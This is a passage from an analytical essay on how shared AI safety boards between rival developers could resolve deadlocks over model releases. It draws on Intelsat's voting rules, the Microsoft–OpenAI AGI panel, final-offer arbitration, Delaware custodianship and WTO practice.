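If the representatives still disagree, either bloc can refer the case to the two chief executives. Both executives must agree, so B keeps its veto, but they can settle other business at the same time.

Altman and Nadella settled a dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2026. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would breach their Azure contract. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the two men negotiated a new agreement personally over several weeks. The Information's podcast episode *OpenAI-Microsoft's Averted Legal Battle, Google’s Pentagon Deal, Musk v Altman Opening Statements* (2026) presents the talks as an effort to avoid a legal war. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI may serve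 customers on any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.

Representatives who vote only on releases could not have put that package together. But the freedom to bargain over other matters is a risk on safety questions. B's chief executive could drop a well-founded objection in return for cheaper computing, and outsiders would see only that the companies had agreed.

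Whoever describes the dispute to the chief executives can also distort it, as Altman allegedly did when he told OpenAI's directors what the joint board had approved. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording in writing, before anyone acts on a decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. A chief executive who had to sign such a record would find it harder to trade a safety objection for a concession.

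The Deployment Safety Board's escalation rule, if it has one, isn't public. Even if the board published a rule, the companies might not use it. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has a formal conciliation procedure for reaching a common position before a vote, but Forethought reports that members have never used it because their blocs reach informal agreements instead.

### Limited deployment

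Any representative can propose releasing the model to fewer people, for a shorter time or with some features removed. This can greatly reduce the danger from misuse. If one user in a million would seriously misuse the model, a trial with 1,000 customers has about a 0.1% chance of including one, while a release to ten million people would reach about ten. A small trial helps much less if the model might cause harm without a malicious user, and it is impossible with open weights, since A can't limit who copies them.

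If a deadlock blocks deployment, B will accept a trial only if it wants the evidence or fears a worse result at a later stage, whereas A has little reason to accept any limits if deployment goes ahead by default. A limited deployment is therefore most likely when neither company is sure of winning.

A would like the trial to grow. If four representatives must renew permission for the trial to continue, B's bloc can end it. But if permission continues until four representatives withdraw it, A's bloc can keep the trial going, perhaps with more customers each month.

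The board could agree in advance on events that would end the trial, such as a set number of serious incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. This would suit a divided board because stopping the trial would not need a new vote.

### Intelsat's falling threshold

Intelsat limited how long a minority could block a decision. Under its 1964 founding treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), members had to seek unanimity first. If they failed, they decided most questions by a majority of weighted votes. For fourteen kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5.

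After 60 days without a decision, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 for four of the fourteen kinds of decision: the type of satellite system, budget categories, contracts and launches. The lower requirement applied only if the decision concerned the experimental stage or the first global network. The other ten kinds, including user charges and technical standards for ground stations, needed the full 12.5 however long the deadlock lasted.

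Under the original voting shares, the United States needed European votes only during those 60 days. It had 61 votes, Western Europe had 30.5, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5, exactly the number of extra votes the United States needed afterwards. Forethought writes that the purpose was to keep the Europeans from blocking decisions indefinitely. A European boycott could not have blocked them either, because the quorum was also 8.5 votes more than the largest member had.

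A falling threshold limits what a holdout can demand. Suppose each day's delay costs the United States $100,000. On the first day, the Europeans can ask for concessions worth up to $6 million, the cost of waiting 60 days. By day 50, they can ask for only $1 million. The Europeans therefore want to settle early, while the United States may prefer to wait if their demands are too high.

On a nine-seat board where developers A, B and C hold three seats each, the threshold for approving a release could start at seven votes, which gives each developer a veto, and fall to five after 60 days. C could then delay A's model but not stop it if B supported the release. This works badly on a two-developer board, because any threshold low enough to end B's veto would also let A approve its own model alone.

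Intelsat's members were mostly choosing equipment and contracts, where delay was a large part of the harm. On a safety board, genuine objections would expire at the same deadline as obstructive ones. A could also submit an unfinished application to start the time limit while B was still waiting for the test results.

### The seventh member

A casting vote lets the chair break a tie at once, but if a developer supplies the chair, that vote will favour the chair's own company. Rotating the chair between the companies doesn't solve this, because each company would submit its models when it held the chair.

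Developers could instead add an independent seventh member and keep the threshold at four votes. If four or more of the original six support a motion, it passes without the new member's vote. If two or fewer support it, it fails even with that vote. The new member therefore decides the result only when the original six split three to three.

If A and B vote as blocs, any two of A, B and the seventh member can pass a motion. Each therefore has a third of the power on the Banzhaf index, although the seventh member has only one of the seven votes. If A chooses her and she reliably supports A, A has four votes and no longer needs B, so the companies would fight hardest over her appointment.

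A good appointment would help a great deal. Suppose she approves 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, as each developer does, and errs independently of them. Of the 1,000 models in the earlier example, the board would wrongly refuse 25 safe ones and release 10 dangerous ones, compared with 171 and 4 under a blocking default. The blocking default would still be better if releasing a dangerous model were more than about 23 times as bad as refusing a safe one, which it could easily be for the most dangerous capabilities.

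A and B could choose her by agreement, but they may deadlock over that too. Instead, they could take turns striking names from a list of five until each has struck two. If the candidates range from friendly to A to friendly to B, the one in the middle remains. Whoever writes the list then has most of the influence, since a list of five people friendly to A produces a member friendly to A.

An outside institution could fill the seventh seat, and should be able to do so without either company's consent. If consent were required, a developer that benefits from the default outcome could keep the seat empty. The United States similarly blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which require consensus among governments, until in December 2019 the body had fewer than the three members it needs to hear an appeal.

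The prospect of reappointment could also influence the seventh member's votes. The economist Orley Ashenfelter argued in *Arbitrator Behavior* (1987) that arbitrators who need both sides' approval for future work have reason to decide as other arbitrators would, so that neither side objects to them. A seventh member who wanted a second term might go further and side with each company in turn, whatever the evidence on each model. A single long term would remove that incentive, though she might still hope for a job at A or B afterwards.

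A chair can be powerful even without a casting vote. Under the permanent rules that took effect in 1973, Intelsat's board decided procedural questions by simple majority and substantive ones by two-thirds. The chairman determined which kind a question was, and the board needed a two-thirds vote to overrule him. The chair of an AI board might have the same power to decide whether a model is new enough to need a review.

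### The AGI panel of Microsoft and OpenAI

Under the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an expert panel decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI alone made that decision under the previous arrangement, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*.

A great deal of money depended on the panel's answer. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft if it did not. Their interests conflicted much more sharply here than over GPT-4, and a vote between the two companies would probably have tied.

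The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies planned to appoint the panel themselves but didn't name the members or the criteria. They also don't seem to have published its size, its voting threshold or what would happen if its members disagreed. If each company chose half the members, the panel could deadlock over the original dispute.

Even the meaning of AGI was uncertain. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites reports that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as OpenAI systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. It is unclear whether the panel would have used that definition, but if it had, it would have needed financial expertise at least as much as technical expertise.

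The provision has probably ended. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they announced the amended agreement, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that no independent panel remains. But neither company's announcement mentions the panel or what happened to the separate deadline for Microsoft's research rights, so the panel might have kept a small role.

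It apparently never heard a case. The companies took away its main job six months after announcing it, when both preferred fixed dates to an uncertain verdict. That was a reasonable way to settle a commercial dispute, but A and B could do the same to a safety panel that refused to approve models they both wanted to release.

The losing side also shouldn't be able to block a panel's ruling. At the WTO, panel rulings take effect automatically unless every member objects, as Forethought explains, so the loser can't block a ruling unless the winner objects too. This rule would work well for A and B when they disagree, but if both wanted the model, they could vote together to set aside the panel's refusal.

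### Arbitration

Arbitrators decide a dispute under a contract, and courts will usually enforce their award. In the United States, a judge can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or arbitrators exceeding their powers, so the companies give up more control than they would with a panel whose findings they can ignore. Commercial arbitration often takes a year or more, so a board would need a much faster version.

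In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any outcome. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one proposal and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. Suppose A and B agree that a model needs more tests but not for how long, and the arbitrator privately thinks 40 days is right.

If A asks for 20 days and B asks for 60, a conventional arbitrator who splits the difference will order 40. B could get 70 by asking for 120 instead. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator chooses the proposal closer to her own view, so B's demand for 120 days could lose to A's 20.

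The companies won't know her view exactly. If they think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60 days, A does best by proposing 20 and B by proposing 60, and each wins half the time. If A proposed 10 instead, it would win less often and the average result would rise from 40 days to about 41. Final-offer arbitration therefore discourages extreme proposals but can still leave the two companies 40 days apart. A company that doesn't want to risk losing has reason to settle near 40.

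The economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 to deal with what labour negotiators call the chilling effect. When both sides expect an arbitrator to split the difference, they hold back concessions and reach fewer agreements on their own. American baseball has used final-offer arbitration for players' salaries since 1974, and most cases settle before a hearing. That fits Stevens's argument, but it doesn't show how many would have settled under conventional arbitration.

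Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Henry Farber and Matthew Spiegel made that comparison in a laboratory, in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1992). Pairs of participants bargained over money under different rules. Disputes were much less common when there was no arbitration and pairs who failed to agree lost the whole sum, so arbitration does seem to discourage agreement. Final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, so Stevens's remedy didn't help in this experiment.

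In the experiment, participants without an arbitrator both lost everything if they failed to agree. On a safety board where a deadlock blocks a product launch, only A loses the launch. Removing arbitration would put pressure on A to give way, but not on B, so the experiment is weaker evidence for leaving a board without an arbitrator than it first appears.

Final-offer arbitration can also produce a dangerous result. Suppose the arbitrator thinks a model needs 60 days of tests, but one side proposes none and the other proposes 200. Zero is closer to 60, so she must choose it and allow the model's release without tests she considers necessary. The method is better suited to deciding fees and schedules than to deciding whether a model is safe.

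### A decision by government

A government can decide against both developers, and they can't amend its powers by contract.

Either company could refer a deadlock to a government official, or the official could step in unasked, as the US commerce secretary did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A company with allies in the administration might deadlock the board deliberately, expecting the official to side with it. If the official has no deadline, the default outcome could remain in place until the official decides.

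A board can refer its ties to a higher body, but that body can deadlock too. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but can't punish a state that breaks the rules. As Forethought describes, its board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. An AI board that referred its ties to an evenly divided commission like the Federal Election Commission would run a similar risk.

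### Remedies from joint ventures

When two companies each own half of a business, many of their contracts include a buy-sell clause to end deadlocks. One partner names a price for half the business, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. Because the first partner doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, it has reason to name a fair price.

The clause can favour the richer partner. Suppose half the business is worth 100 to A and 120 to B, but B can raise only 60 in cash. A names a price of 70. B would like to buy but can't, so it has to sell, and A gets something worth 100 for 70. Companies often include these clauses but rarely trigger them, according to *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (2010) by Richard Brooks, Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier. Their theory attributes this to one partner knowing more about the business than the other, and their experiments supported it.

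If the partners have no workable deadlock clause, a court may intervene. In Delaware, a judge can appoint a custodian when a corporation's directors are too divided to act, its shareholders can't end the division, and the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury.

The best-known example is TransPerfect, a translation company that Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting founded in 1992. Elting owned half, Shawe 49% and his mother 1%. The two founders were the only directors, and they fought over pay, hiring and the distribution of profits while the company remained profitable. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered a custodian to sell the company. The state's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017, though one of the five justices thought the law didn't allow a court to force shareholders to sell their stock. Shawe bought Elting's half for $385 million in 2018, four years after she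 asked the court to intervene.

A buy-sell clause, which lets one owner buy out the other, can't work for a safety board. When two founders separate, one can still run a translation business well, but if developer A buys developer B's half of the board, A reviews its own models alone. Delaware lets either partner in certain fifty-fifty ventures ask a court to dissolve the business, but dissolving a safety board would leave nobody to review the model.

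Appointing a custodian fits slightly better, because the custodian can break ties while the business continues. But the law protects the corporation from injury, and a dangerous release might injure the public without hurting the board's own corporation. A board that A and B created by contract, without forming a corporation, couldn't use the custodian statute. Four years would also be far too long for a model that may be obsolete in one.

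Delaware has a milder remedy for some small corporations whose shareholders have chosen "close" status. A judge can appoint an impartial provisional director, who votes like any other director until the deadlock ends. This director resembles the seventh member described above, but is appointed by a court. Of the joint-venture remedies, this one would transfer best to a shared oversight board, though the judge would still need to find somebody who understood the test results and had no ties to either company.

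### A member's freedom to leave

All the private procedures work only if the loser stays on the board. Suppose A would lose 100 by obeying a refusal, but only 50 by leaving the board (30 in penalties and 20 in benefits such as access to shared test results). A will leave and release the model. It will accept a refusal only if it would lose less than 50 by obeying, whether the refusal comes from the seventh member, a panel or an arbitrator.

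Those decision-makers will know this too. A chair who expects A to walk out may approve the model with mild conditions to keep the board together, so A can benefit from its freedom to leave without using it. B's threat to leave is much weaker, because if B leaves a two-developer board, the board ends and A no longer needs anyone's approval.

Intelsat made leaving slow and somewhat expensive. A government had to give three months' notice, and its telecommunications company still owed its existing debts and a contribution to future costs from contracts already signed. If the company and the remaining members couldn't agree on that contribution within three months, the remaining members set it. Those terms protected the other investors in a satellite network, but they would do less for a safety board, where the remaining members would mostly want to keep a dangerous model off the market and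 A might wait out the notice period. Even a rule that kept A bound in pending cases would fail if A left before submitting its next model.

Members are more likely to stay on a board when they need each other for something else. Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing once made it hard for OpenAI to defy its partner. The April 2026 agreement reduced that dependence by letting OpenAI use any cloud provider, so OpenAI could probably now leave any joint board the companies still have more easily.

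The largest members can also end a deadlock by leaving together and forming a new body. According to Forethought, Western powers accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, partly because withdrawal was easy. When some members resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the major traders agreed to withdraw and form the WTO under a new treaty. The others had to follow or lose their trade benefits. On a three-developer board, A and B could resign, write a charter without C's veto and invite C to join.
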